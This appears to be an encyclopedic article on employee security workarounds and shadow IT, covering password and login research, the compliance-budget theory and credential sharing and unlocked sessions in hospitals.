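# Workplace workarounds and shadow IT as responses to burdensome security rules

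## What security workarounds are and where the study of them began

A security workaround is a way of getting work done that avoids a security control, or defeats its purpose, without any intent to harm. A control is any rule or technical measure that protects systems, data, buildings or people, such as a login, a locked door or an approval step. Using workarounds is generally called circumvention. Researchers have found it in hospitals, banks and ordinary offices, mostly among people who accept that security matters and are trying to do their jobs.

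In January 2007 South Warwickshire General Hospitals NHS Trust, in England, made a security workaround official. The trust had introduced a new patient administration system the month before, and staff logged on with personal smartcards, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. The trust's board decided that this was too long for a busy accident and emergency department and let clinicians in part of it share cards, according to Digital Health's *South Warwickshire authorises shared smartcard use* (2007). A consultant in the department said sharing saved precious time. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, objected that it weakened security and disrupted the audit trail, the record of who has opened which part of a patient's file. Connecting for Health, the body responsible for the national NHS computer programme, had earlier advised that sharing a card was misconduct. After the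 decision was reported, Connecting for Health seemed to retreat and said that individual trusts were responsible, as Hogge (2007) noted in *South Warwickshire clinicians sharing smart cards*.

The control in this case is the personal smartcard login. The clinicians' primary task, the work the hospital pays them to do, is treating patients, and logging in is a secondary step. Sharing the card is the workaround, an unusual one because management approved it. The trust even argued that a clause on team working in the national policy allowed it. But the card was meant to link each viewing of a record to one person, and sharing it defeats that purpose even with management's approval.

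If the clinicians had given up on the system and kept patient notes in a personal cloud account, they would have been using shadow IT, which is hardware, software or online services that people use for work without the approval of the organisation's IT function. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), instead emphasises that these are "unknown assets", because an employer cannot manage risks it doesn't know about. Unapproved AI systems are called shadow AI. In September 2026, the NCSC extended its advice to cover them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

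Shadow security is a separate concept, covering the protective measures that staff devise themselves in place of official ones they find unworkable. The term comes from *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016), a doctoral thesis on two large organisations. *Normal and Easy* (Song, Faklaris and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from a worker at a small manufacturing firm, where staff kept shared passwords on a board next to the computers. They took the passwords down when a stranger joined the firm and put them back up once the newcomer had finished probation. South Warwickshire had a similar arrangement, though the trust vouched for it rather than the staff. The two computers stood in a secure area that only the department's clinical staff could enter, which provided part of the access control that the card was meant to provide.

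### Which rule-breaking counts

A security workaround is a deliberate breach of a security rule by an employee who means no harm but finds that the rule gets in the way of their work. Malicious breaches are not workarounds. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) mentions one such breach, in which a hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. The term also excludes mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong address, and breaches by people who have never heard of the rule.

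Workarounds seem to make up a large share of security violations. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, asked more than 330 remote employees to report on their own rule-following over two weeks. Some 67% broke a security policy at least once in the ten working days, with an average of one lapse in every 20 job tasks. When people knowingly broke a rule, they did so in 85% of cases to do their job better, to get something they needed or to help someone else work, and in 3% to cause harm. These self-reports leave out breaches that people did not know they were committing. The 3% is probably too low, since people with a grudge have good reason not to mention it, but malicious breaches would have to be heavily underreported to close the gap.

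The same act can be different kinds of rule-breaking. Someone using a colleague's PIN may have been lent it as a favour or may be committing fraud. Shadow IT is especially mixed. The NCSC says that it rarely comes from malice, but its list of causes includes both staff who cannot get a tool they need and staff who do not realise that a personal tool carries any risk. The first group is circumventing the rules, while the second is unaware of the problem and might need only training.

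Workarounds also differ in what people are avoiding:

- Proving identity. In a banking case from Smith, Koppel and colleagues (2015), in *Mismorphism*, employees routinely logged in as a colleague who had held the right authorisation and had since died.
- Ending a session. Some hospital computers have a sensor that logs the user out when they walk away, and clinicians put upturned Styrofoam cups over the sensors.
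- Permission limits. Workers who face a long wait for official access to a document borrow the password of someone who already has it.
- Physical barriers. Koppel and colleagues found emergency supply rooms with locked doors and the lock code written on the door.
- Approved tools. Staff put sensitive work files in a personal cloud account so that they can open them on another device.
- Review and approval steps. A doctor tells a nurse to go ahead with a medicine and enters the order in the record system later, a practice that Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, recorded at a Dutch hospital.

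The same technique can serve several of these purposes. People share passwords to skip a slow login, to get past a permission limit, or to avoid paying for each user of a service, so fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

### From blaming users to examining the controls

Security professionals in the 1990s had reasons to distrust users. A password protects nothing unless it is secret and hard to guess, and earlier research had found that people chose passwords with as few characters as possible and kept them until someone showed that they were compromised. US federal standards recommended changing passwords frequently, to limit the damage from unnoticed thefts. They also recommended that each password belong to one person, so that an organisation could trace actions to individuals and would not need a new password whenever somebody left a group. The need-to-know principle,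 which came from the military, was to tell users little, because a security mechanism is easier to attack when more people know about it. Stricter rules and fewer explanations make sense if users are careless by nature.

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, accepted the observations about behaviour but rejected the inference that users are careless by nature. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the work began when the telecoms company BT, faced with rising help-desk costs, asked Sasse to find out why its staff had so much trouble with passwords. Adams and Sasse collected 139 replies to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company, "Organisation A", and the rest from users in organisations around the world. They then held 30 in-depth interviews at Organisation A and at a construction company, "Organisation B". They analysed the material with grounded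 theory, a method that derives categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand. They identified four factors: how many passwords people had, what the passwords had to contain, whether the rules fitted the way people worked, and how users saw the threats and the sensitivity of the information.

The paper's best-known finding is that 50% of respondents wrote their passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so 50% is a minimum.

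Interviewees blamed the rules for their workarounds. One said that monthly changes forced him to write his password down. Others numbered a single word (name1, name2, name3), but similar items interfere with one another in memory, and these users ended up writing their passwords down as well. Apart from the burden on memory, users objected to rules that didn't fit how they worked. Organisation A required individual passwords for group work, and its teams wanted shared ones. Organisation B set group passwords even for personal material such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected them, in effect asking for the more secure option.

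Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. People who bypass a control they cannot tolerate then think less of security in general and take less care with the next password. One interviewee reasoned that since everyone already knew about the password note in the drawer, it might as well go on the screen. The security department sees the note, concludes that users are hopeless, and introduces a stricter rule that demands more effort.

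The paper does not acquit users of everything. Many had no idea how password cracking works. One thought his wife's maiden name a safe choice because a stranger would be unlikely to guess it. Users often rated customer databases and financial data as less sensitive than personnel files. Much of what Adams and Sasse found was therefore ignorance and not circumvention, and they put it down largely to the need-to-know principle, which had kept users uninformed. One interviewee actually strengthens the case for the other side. He used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they, and not he, would take the blame if anything went wrong. That is hard to call well-meant, and it is just what individual passwords and audit trails exist to prevent. (He was also the only user to have made the connection with tracking. Most had not considered that anyone might follow their actions, which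 makes an audit trail a poor deterrent.)

The claim that badly fitting controls cause insecure behaviour rests mainly on people's explanations of their own conduct, and someone with a password on a sticky note has an obvious interest in blaming the rule. Adams and Sasse did not compare behaviour before and after a rule changed. Their most persuasive evidence is that users in Organisation B, where security was lax and the threats were easy to see, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which would be surprising if carelessness were a fixed trait.

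Later researchers mostly took the same approach and focused on explaining the control. Some treated employees' willingness to put effort into security as a limited supply, known as the compliance budget. Smith and colleagues gathered close to 300 examples of circumvention and related trouble from 285 sources, and traced them to mismatches between the work as an administrator imagines it, the rules as the computer enforces them, and the work as people actually do it. Song and colleagues went further and argued that account sharing at work is a norm, not a workaround. Teams share accounts because they want one place for their work, and most account software assumes a single user. Their argument is reasonable where no rule forbids sharing, as may be true of a shop's only Facebook page, because there is no control to avoid. But if a login exists to show who did what, sharing defeats that purpose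 even when it is normal practice.

### Why workarounds are hard to count

An access log shows which login was used but can't confirm who used it. Song and colleagues point out that systems treat everyone with the same login as one user, so nobody can later tell their activity apart. A team that shares an account can therefore look like one employee following the rules. This weakens the reassurance South Warwickshire's acting IT director gave the board, that the help desk had logged no incidents involving shared cards or unattended sessions. If someone had looked at a record without good reason, the shared card would have made it very hard to identify them.

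Technical settings can mislead in the same way. An administrator who installs the walk-away sensors believes sessions now end sooner. But a sensor covered with a Styrofoam cup keeps the session open indefinitely. Smith and colleagues note that the administrator may never learn that the new control has increased the exposure.

Managers often have little wish to look for workarounds. Koppel and colleagues found that in most healthcare settings workarounds went unpunished and unnoticed, and that experienced staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. A nurse who learned to use a shared login in her first week may not think of it as breaking a rule, and so would have no reason to report it in a survey about rule-breaking.

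Survey results on password sharing vary widely. Song and colleagues cite one survey in which 23% of 1,167 US respondents sometimes shared passwords within their work group, and another in which 34% of 1,507 US adults had shared passwords or accounts with co-workers. In a third, conducted on Facebook, almost 74% of 299 Israeli medical staff had obtained a colleague's password. The populations differ, and so do the questions (some concern giving out a password, others getting one), so the figures do not give a rate for workers in general. Song and colleagues themselves report an average of 11 shared accounts per person, but for the first of their two surveys they recruited only people who already shared at least one.

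Even a well-chosen sample may not answer the question the researcher meant to ask. Gerdin, Kolkowska and Grönlund (2024), in *What goes around comes around*, had 17 Swedish public-sector employees think aloud while answering standard items from research on policy compliance. The items concerned how serious a threat was and what people thought of following the rules. Respondents' interpretations often differed substantially from the definitions behind the items, and some respondents wavered between two reasonable answers to the same item.

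Some people also conceal their workarounds. Boonstra and colleagues spent about an hour with each of six users of the Dutch hospital's record system and held 17 interviews. Doctors talked quite openly about leaving fields blank and keeping their own files in Word, but none admitted to sharing login details, which clearly broke hospital policy. The researchers never saw it happen either, yet five members of the support staff said that it did. The NCSC warns that punishment makes concealment worse, because colleagues of the person who gets into trouble stop mentioning their own unapproved practices.

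## How the cost of complying leads people to stop

A slow login like the one at South Warwickshire is a small nuisance if it happens once, but a much bigger one for somebody who logs in repeatedly during a busy shift. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) argue that people stop following security rules as such burdens add up. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not comply. The key factors were the costs and benefits of compliance that employees experienced or expected for themselves, and those they thought it had for the organisation.

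According to the theory, employees will put only so much effort into security measures that have no obvious benefit for their own work. Each measure uses some of that effort, until the total reaches a limit called the compliance budget. Beautement and colleagues call the point where a person reaches this limit the compliance threshold. At that point, according to a passage that Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) quote in *Authentication Diary Study*, "the individual no longer has the will to comply with official requirements". Seventeen interviews can show what sort of reasons people give, but not how common each reason is or where the limit lies.

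### What employees weigh

Sasse's lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list what employees consider when deciding whether to comply. They consider the physical and mental effort, and the interference with their primary task from failures (being locked out when a report is due, for example), delays, and having to restart the work afterwards. They also consider the risks to themselves, from lost productivity to sanctions, and the risks to the organisation's money and reputation. They weigh each of these by how likely they think it is.

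Sasse adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that perceived burden adds up across tasks. An employee might therefore tolerate a screen lock, an encrypted memory stick or an expiring password on its own, but give up on one of them when faced with all three.

For a single control, an inequality can express the choice. A person circumvents when

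C > W + pF + sH

where the terms, all in the same unit (minutes of effort, say), are:

- C, the cost of complying, as the person experiences it.
- W, the workaround's own cost, such as the trouble of finding a colleague who will lend a password.
- p, the chance of being caught, and F, the penalty. Multiplied together they give the expected penalty.
- H, the added expected harm, meaning the extra probability of a breach times the damage it would do, and s, the share of that harm that the person would bear.

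For many office workarounds, the right-hand side is small. A Styrofoam cup costs nothing. The chance of being caught is low if the access log shows only which login somebody used, and a heavy penalty adds little when p is close to zero. Most of the damage from a breach would fall on the employer, its customers or its patients, so s is small too. Even a moderately burdensome control can therefore make C larger than the right-hand side.

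The compliance budget affects C, the cost of complying. If people have a limited budget, a new rule about memory sticks might make them less likely to lock their screens, because it uses up effort they would otherwise have spent on locking them. The new rule would have no such effect if people judged every control separately. The theory adds this link between rules to the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

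The inequality would be more realistic if it counted harm to others that a person cares about, as well as harm to that person. Inglesant and Sasse (2010), in *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, discuss the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that consumers who choose weak passwords may be acting rationally, since the effort of a strong one is immediate and certain while the loss from an attack is small and uncertain. They reply that this does not apply to a workplace, where losing student records or staff details could be enormously expensive. But the university's loss enters an administrator's calculation only through s, unless the administrator also cares what happens to the university. Inglesant and Sasse's interviewees apparently did care, and Beautement and colleagues also found that people took the organisation's interests into account.

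### A stricter timeout that leaves more sessions open

If a tighter control raises C, it can push people who used to comply into circumvention. The following example is invented. On an imaginary hospital ward, computers lock after ten idle minutes. A nurse who complies leaves a session open and unattended for 60 minutes a shift, a few minutes at a time. A nurse who defeats the timeout leaves one open for 240 minutes. If 10% of the staff circumvent, the average is

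0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 240 = 78 minutes.

The hospital then cuts the timeout to two minutes. Compliant staff now leave sessions open for only 20 minutes a shift, while circumventers still leave them open for 240. If half the staff find the new rule intolerable and circumvent it, the average becomes

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 240 = 130 minutes.

So the stricter rule has made the ward less secure, even though it works as intended on everyone who obeys it. Out of every 100 staff, 50 keep complying, and each leaves sessions open for 40 minutes less than before. Ten were already circumventing the rule and don't change. The other 40 start circumventing it, and each adds 180 minutes of open sessions, enough to cancel the gain from four or five people who comply.

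If x is the share of staff who circumvent the two-minute rule, the two rules are equally good when 20(1 − x) + 240x = 78, which gives x = 58/220, or about 26%. Below that share, the stricter rule helps. If circumvention stayed at 10%, it would bring the average down from 78 to 42 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long the workaround leaves sessions open. If circumventers left them open for 120 minutes instead of 240, the stricter rule would do harm only once 46% of staff circumvented it. The example also treats every unattended minute as equally dangerous, which is wrong if some computers are in a locked room and others in a public corridor. To use this arithmetic, a hospital would need to know how many of its staff circumvent the current rule and how many would circumvent the new one. The second number is hard to get without trying the new rule.

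### Simulating stricter password rules

Simulating users lets researchers explore such effects without experimenting on a workforce. Kothari, Blythe and colleagues (2015) did this for passwords in *Measuring the Security Impacts of Password Policies Using Cognitive Behavioral Agent-Based Modeling*. They note that security should in theory fall steadily as a timeout gets longer, but that real users can produce curves with quite different shapes. They left timeouts for later and first simulated people who have accounts on many services, each with its own password rules.

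Each simulated user has a "cognitive burden", which depends on how many passwords they remember and how different those passwords are from each other. The difference is measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one password into another. Remembering "name1" adds five units, because it takes five keystrokes to build from nothing, but then remembering "name2" adds only one more. Each service also adds one unit, for remembering which password goes with it. While the burden is low, the user invents a new password for each account, always the weakest that the rules permit. Above a first threshold, the user tries to reuse an old password, and above a second, the user writes the password down. Users also gradually forget passwords they don't use, and then have to reset them.

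Attackers can get into an account in three ways: by guessing the password or exploiting a flaw in the service, by finding a note with the password written on it, or by stealing the password from another service where the user has reused it. Kothari and colleagues set the risk parameter for each at 0.25 and measured security as the average probability that an account is safe from all three.

They then gave users 24 accounts and varied the rules, from weak requirements everywhere to strong requirements everywhere. The strictest rules lowered security in only some of the settings. These rules tended to be best for users with low or middling thresholds, but a less strict mix could do better for users with the highest thresholds, who could tolerate the most burden before resorting to workarounds.

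Stricter rules did more damage among users with more capacity because these users kept many different passwords when the rules were mild, and stricter rules threatened that variety. Users with less capacity were already reusing passwords and writing them down under most of the policies, so stricter rules had little good behaviour left to discourage and at least made the passwords harder to guess. In the invented ward, too, the damage comes from people who switch. Kothari and colleagues suspected that strict rules would also backfire for users with less capacity if reuse attacks were more likely to succeed, but they left that for future work.

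Kothari and colleagues also varied how readily users wrote passwords down. Security was fairly good when users wrote them down at the slightest strain, worse when they held out longer, and better again when they could hold out almost indefinitely. Users in the middle range tried to remember too much, so they reused passwords. Those who wrote passwords down early had less to remember and could use a different one for every account. The researchers conclude that an employer who worries more about reuse than about passwords being stolen from a wallet might sensibly give staff a card to write them on.

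These results depend on assumptions the researchers chose. They ran each setting only six times, with a pool of about thirty possible passwords. The simulated users have no colleagues to borrow a password from and face no punishment. Most importantly for the compliance budget, the thresholds are written into the program, so the simulation can show what would happen if people had such limits but not that they have them. Kothari and colleagues say the model needs further validation and decline to recommend specific policies. The group worked on validation in *Validating an Agent-Based Model of Human Password Behavior* (2016). The first simulation does show that stricter password rules are not always safer, even when everyone behaves reasonably, and that whether they are safer depends on which attack is most likely.

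### What password rules cost in practice

Inglesant and Sasse measured the load on real employees. They asked 32 people to note down every use of a password for a working week and then interviewed them about each password. Fifteen worked at a large university and 17 at a large financial services company. The diaries yielded 982 usable entries and 144 distinct passwords. Both employers required a mixture of character types, but their rules differed in other ways:

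| | University | Financial company |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 characters |
| Forced change | Every 4 months | Every 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to any of the last 12 | Not identical to any of the last 9 |
| Logging in | Same password, typed again for each service | One login for most systems |
| Staff who wrote the main password down | 9 of 15 | None |

The company made its staff change passwords more often, but none of them wrote the main one down. Inglesant and Sasse think this is clearly because company staff could make a small change to the old password, while university staff had to come up with a completely new one and learn it. This is plausible, and it suggests that learning a new password takes more effort than changing an old one. But 12 of the 17 people at the company belonged to its security team, who may be more likely to follow the rules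 or less willing to admit breaking them, and the single login also made passwords easier to manage. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

University employees who forgot a password had to call or visit the helpdesk, and the new password then took up to two hours to reach all the systems. This is the failure cost on Sasse's list, and the fear of it affected people's behaviour before anything had gone wrong. One employee kept putting off a compulsory change, saying they were "too busy to risk forgetting the password". Part-time staff had particular trouble learning a new password in the first few days, and one of them relied on a written clue on Monday mornings.

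The company's easier rules weakened security. At least three of its five human resources staff described main passwords that were plainly weak, such as an object on the desk followed by a number, and considered them secure or fairly secure. Making only small changes to a password also makes the next one predictable. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied real password histories in 2010 and found that somebody who knows an expired password can often work out its successor. A predictable change therefore does little to stop a thief who already has the old password, yet the user still has to do the work of changing it. Official guidance has since changed to recommend against routine expiry.

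Steves and colleagues carried out their diary study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that itself publishes password guidance. Twenty-three employees kept a 24-hour record of the times they had to prove who they were to a person or a machine. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) reports 528 of these events, an average of 23 per person, with a range from 4 to 40. Something went wrong in 48 of them, usually a typing error. These counts may be low, since many participants left out their logins outside work.

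The time involved was modest. Sasse and colleagues estimated that typing a username and a password that met the rules took a practised user about 10 seconds. If all 23 events had taken that long, the total would have been under four minutes a day. It is hard to see why anybody would circumvent security to save four minutes, and harder still to see why people would describe it as a battle. (Some employees have it much worse. Sasse's slides give examples of 30 minutes a day spent logging in and two hours a month spent updating passwords.)

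The interviews suggest that being interrupted bothered people far more than the time lost. NIST computers locked after 15 minutes without input, often while the user was sitting in front of the screen thinking or reading. One employee described going to fetch a security token, being stopped in the corridor for a chat, and coming back with only a fuzzy idea of the message that had seemed clear before. Some people would rather spend several minutes looking for a piece of paper with a password on it than try to recall it, because searching took less mental effort. In the earlier study, employees at the financial company unlocked their screens 317 times and said it was not much of an interruption, because they had usually just come back from getting a drink. The typing was much the same in both places, but at NIST it interrupted work and at the company it followed a break, so an employer that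 counts only minutes will misjudge the burden.

Most NIST participants coped without breaking the rules. They used password managers, gave several systems the same password, saved up tasks that needed the same login, or logged in early when they expected an urgent request. They thought it unacceptable to bypass the agency's security requirements. This may be partly because the agency was studying its own staff, and Steves and colleagues say that participants were cautious about criticising it. Several kept sessions alive by moving the mouse or checking their email, which is still a workaround, though a mild one.

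Others gave up part of their work. One employee refused an agency laptop because its encrypted disk required an additional login. People without laptops could not be reached on business trips, so colleagues waited several days for answers. Another employee who had an idea in the evening would usually leave it until the next day, because a short email was not worth the trouble of logging in from home. The inequality leaves out the option of not doing the task, which someone can choose when both the control and the workaround seem too burdensome. An employer that looks only for violations will not notice the work left undone.

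### Whether there really is a budget

Nobody has given the compliance budget an amount or a period, as a financial budget would have. Steves and colleagues say that users cannot quantify it, although they are aware of getting tired of security over time. It is also unclear whether the budget refills overnight, after a holiday or never. If the only sign that people have reached their limit is that they have stopped complying, the limit does not explain why they stopped.

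Researchers can measure some of the factors that lead people to stop complying. Sasse's slides mention laboratory work that used a standard workload questionnaire to measure how much effort people felt a task required. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, describes a nine-item scale on which employees rate how burdensome they find security recommendations and, separately, how legitimate and effective they find them. The two ratings predict intentions to comply in different ways. These instruments measure how burdensome a person finds a control at the time, but not how much more burden the person would accept.

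There is some evidence that the burden of complying accumulates. In their diaries, NIST participants recorded 42 logins to their own computers, with an average frustration of only 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet almost half the participants complained about the timed lockouts in interviews. Trivial annoyances may have added up to a significant burden, as the budget theory would predict. But memory may also have exaggerated the burden. Before the diary day, some participants asked for extra forms because they expected to log in more often than the standard pack allowed, and several were later surprised by how few logins they had recorded. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher on multitasking, suggested to the team that people notice the mental effort of authentication because someone else imposes it. The difference between actual and perceived burden may not matter much for predicting behaviour,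 since people act on the perceived burden, but it matters for an employer deciding whether to remove logins or only make them less irritating.

A proper test of the compliance budget would add a new control in one area and measure whether compliance with an unrelated, unchanged control then fell. The compliance budget predicts a drop, while ordinary cost-benefit reasoning predicts no change. Neither diary study tested this prediction, so for now the compliance budget is best treated as a useful metaphor.

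Habit could account for much of the same behaviour. The nurse who covers a sensor may weigh the effort against the risk on her first day, but by her hundredth shift she probably no longer weighs them. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the University College London blog Bentham's Gaze, likewise describes employees as following rules of thumb and settling for what is good enough instead of working out the best choice. Kothari and colleagues built something similar into their software. One part of the simulated mind deliberates and another reacts to surface cues, and the second gains influence under stress or time pressure.

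If people stop complying because of the cost, they should start again fairly soon after a control gets easier, but if they are acting from habit, hospital staff will keep the cup on the sensor even after the hospital relaxes the timeout. The password studies did not follow anyone through such a change, and Steves and colleagues called for more research on habits.

Habit and the cost of complying are partly compatible explanations, though, because practice makes a behaviour easier. Inglesant and Sasse's participants typed 59 of their 144 passwords "automatically", including complex ones that they used every day, so practice had made complying easy. A compulsory change discards a habit that favours the rule and makes the user learn again from scratch, which helps to explain why such changes caused so much resentment. In the inequality, habit lowers C for someone who usually complies and W for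 someone who usually doesn't, which would make both kinds of behaviour persist.

Research on security fatigue adds a feeling to what is otherwise an account of choices. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026), a study of computing students, sets fatigue beside the compliance budget. In its account of fatigue, constant vigilance and a stream of warnings, password requirements and alerts wear people down until they become complacent. A tired person need not have decided that any particular control is a bad bargain. If fatigue carries over from one control to another, it would also supply the mechanism that the budget lacks, and people worn out by passwords might then ignore a warning that takes two seconds to read. (AI agents that keep asking for permission raise the same worry.)

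The evidence from NIST that fatigue leads people to stop complying is suggestive at best. Sasse and colleagues adopted the term "authentication fatigue" because several participants said they were tired of aspects of logging in, but they did not measure tiredness separately from annoyance or from the belief that the rules were pointless. These problems call for different remedies, since fewer prompts might help an exhausted employee but won't persuade one who thinks, as some at NIST suspected, that passwords do not stop serious attackers. *Confident yet Concerned* also raises the possibility of resignation, after finding that students were interested in security but had little confidence in their own ability. Many of the NIST employees seemed resigned as well, and one called authentication a cost of doing business there, but they mostly kept complying.

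## Shared logins and open sessions in hospitals

An employee at NIST who found logging in too much trouble could leave an email until the next day, but a nurse can't delay a patient's painkillers that long, so nurses have more reason to get round a control that is in the way. Logging in is also more of a nuisance in hospitals, because staff share computers, walk from room to room and use several systems with separate logins. In *Understanding Cybersecurity Practices in Emergency Departments*, Stobert, Barrera and colleagues (2020) surveyed 347 staff of Canadian emergency departments, mostly doctors. About 90% had to log in to at least some systems more than once a shift, and 43% had to do so for every system.

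Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital whose record system blocked anyone still logged in elsewhere from logging in, without usefully indicating where the open session was. Nurses there often had to leave a computer in the middle of a task. A nurse already gowned for surgery might then discover that she had left a session open, and would have to take the gown off or shout for a colleague outside the sterile area to log her out.

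Delays can also hurt patients. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent reported that operations were delayed by up to 90 minutes because the record system would not load the patients and there was no support at night. Another reported that the blood ordering process failed in an emergency, so the patient received O-negative blood instead of a fully compatible transfusion. These problems were technical faults, not security controls, but clinicians who have experienced one are unlikely to be patient with a slow login.

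### Passwords, timeouts, permissions and notes

The 2015 study by Koppel and colleagues covers most of the controls that clinicians bypass. The researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed some of them, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT managers and IT workers. They also collected reports from medical discussion lists and earlier research. These methods are good for finding out what kinds of workaround exist, but they can't show how many clinicians use each one, and the paper gives no rates. Its claim that workarounds are the norm is the judgement of people who had spent a lot of time on wards.

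Individual passwords suit people who each have their own computer, but everyone on a ward may need the same machine at short notice. Koppel and colleagues saw whole units share one password for a medical device, written on a note taped to the device, so it kept out nobody who could reach the machine. One supplier of health software handed out stickers for staff to write their username and password on and put on the monitor. A medical practice threw away a computer that held a Word document of employees' passwords, with a shortcut to it on the desktop.

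People who rarely log in have trouble keeping up with password expiry rules. Some doctors have to see patients at a particular hospital only once a month. One physician complained that resetting an expired password at the help desk could take as long as treating patients afterwards.

Timeouts and walk-away sensors treat an idle computer as abandoned, but clinicians often step away and come straight back. Besides the hospital with Styrofoam cups on its sensors, the researchers knew of another where the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. This is probably safer, since somebody stays near the computers. With a cup on the sensor, any passer-by can read the record or add to it, and the next clinician may enter an order without noticing that the screen shows a different patient's record.

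One doctor used a dictation system that timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. The doctor estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day, which would mean nearly 90 logins, or one every nine or ten minutes. This may be an overestimate, like the guesses of several NIST employees, but even half as many logins would be a heavy burden.

Some clinicians leave sessions open to be helpful. Koppel and colleagues cite the researcher Rosa Heckle, who saw clinicians offer the next person their open session as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. At the same site, IT staff had set up a keyboard shortcut for logging out, but not on every machine, so people who used it sometimes walked away believing they had logged out when they hadn't.

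Access permissions fit people who have one job and stay in it. Residents, doctors in specialist training, change departments every 30 days, and colleagues may ask them about former patients whose records the residents can no longer open. A specialist in infectious diseases may also sit on the committee that reviews medication errors, and so need access to the pharmacy's system. In some hospitals, nurses sometimes log in as nurses and sometimes as doctors. The hospital then can no longer limit who can do what or keep an accurate record of who did it.

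Hospitals also want a single electronic record that staff update as things happen, but many nurses carry a page they call the "nurse's brain", which lists everything they have to do for all their patients. It sometimes includes things they would not want in the formal record, such as a warning about an unpleasant relative. Doctors keep their own "shadow notes". Colleagues can't search these papers, and no login protects them.

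A rule about accurate records can lead to an open session. At one hospital, nurses had to record the minute a patient entered the operating theatre, which was two minutes' walk from the computer. When records were on paper, they added two minutes to the current time and wrote that down before setting off. The new system did not accept future times, so they stayed logged in, turned off the monitor, and came back afterwards to enter the time.

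### How many clinicians share logins

In 2017, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues published an Israeli survey, *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, in which almost 74% of respondents had received a colleague's login. They sent a four-question form to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. The form asked whether anyone had ever shared a login with the respondent, because the researchers thought people would be less willing to say whether they had given out their own.

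Of the 220 people who said yes, 171 estimated how many logins they had received, nearly five on average. All 45 residents said yes, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. The reasons also differed sharply by role:

| Group | Had no account but needed one (everyone else) | Account did not permit what the job required (everyone else) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (28%) | 56% (25%) |
| Interns | 83% (33%) | 69% (24%) |
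| Nurses | 10% (61%) | 15% (45%) |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute this to how hospitals issue accounts. Israeli medical students can change departments every week, but registering for an account is slow, so they may start work without one. Junior doctors also take on tasks that their accounts do not allow, especially when a department is short of staff. Nurses have a defined list of duties, which makes it easier to match their permissions to their work, and they can pass anything else to a doctor. The comparisons cover about 280 people, more than the 220 who had received someone else's login, so the nurses' percentages may be low partly because fewer of them had received one. For a student without an account, complying means not doing the work, which is a much bigger problem than a slow login.

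The survey can't show how common sharing is. The researchers estimated that about 2,500 people saw it, and only 12% replied. The share of those 2,500 who had ever received a colleague's login would be 9% if none of the people who didn't reply had received one, and 97% if all of them had. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior doctor might have answered yes because of a single night as an intern. But even the lowest figure would mean that more than 200 people had received a login they were not supposed to have.

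Stobert and colleagues recruited through the mailing lists of six professional organisations, which reached at least 1,500 people. In their survey, 53% of respondents had used a hospital system under someone else's login. The researchers describe this as something respondents did "regularly", but they asked only whether respondents ever did it, so the figure shows only that 53% had done it at least once. They also excluded residents, and every resident in the Israeli survey had received a colleague's login, so the figure for everyone working in these departments could be higher.

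Students seem to borrow logins elsewhere too. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, 145 students (59% of those surveyed) said they had used a professional's credentials to open patients' electronic records.

Open sessions are easier to count, because an observer can see them by walking round a ward. For *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, Mohammed, Chandran and colleagues (2021) audited one wing of a hospital in north-west England. When an assessor found an unlocked computer with nobody at it, they waited three minutes to see if anyone came back. Of 36 unattended computers, 18 were unlocked. Five months later, after reminders by email, on posters and on the computers themselves, 15 of 62 were unlocked. When the researchers repeated the audit at another NHS trust, which still used mostly paper notes, only 10% of computers were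 locked.

Mohammed and colleagues also interviewed 13 junior doctors at the first hospital. Their reasons for not locking a computer included that they struggled to find another one, expected to be back in a minute, and feared losing unsaved work. One said that if they locked the computer in the surgical seminar room and left, it would not be available when they returned. Three of the 13 did not know that leaving a computer unlocked broke the rules, so some of the open sessions were probably not workarounds.

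### Workarounds that outlast a new system

Workarounds can persist after staff have had time to get used to a new system. Boonstra and colleagues visited the internal medicine department of the Dutch hospital they studied more than two years after it had introduced its record system. They found 11 kinds of workaround still in use, and doctors were responsible for nine of them.

Several workarounds involved entering whatever the system required. Doctors dismissed pop-up warnings unread because there were so many. One doctor described making up data to get past a compulsory question that blocked prescribing until it was answered. A nurse who emptied a catheter bag at 11 p.m. recorded the time as 9:59 p.m. because the system closed the day at 10 p.m. Doctors who wanted to order blood tests in advance recorded that the patient's visit had begun, which could produce a bill for a patient who never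 turned up.

The researchers give two reasons why such habits last, neither of which goes away with practice. First, doctors are ultimately responsible for their patients and have the professional standing to depart from a prescribed procedure. Second, the system's supplier may not support the changes a department needs.

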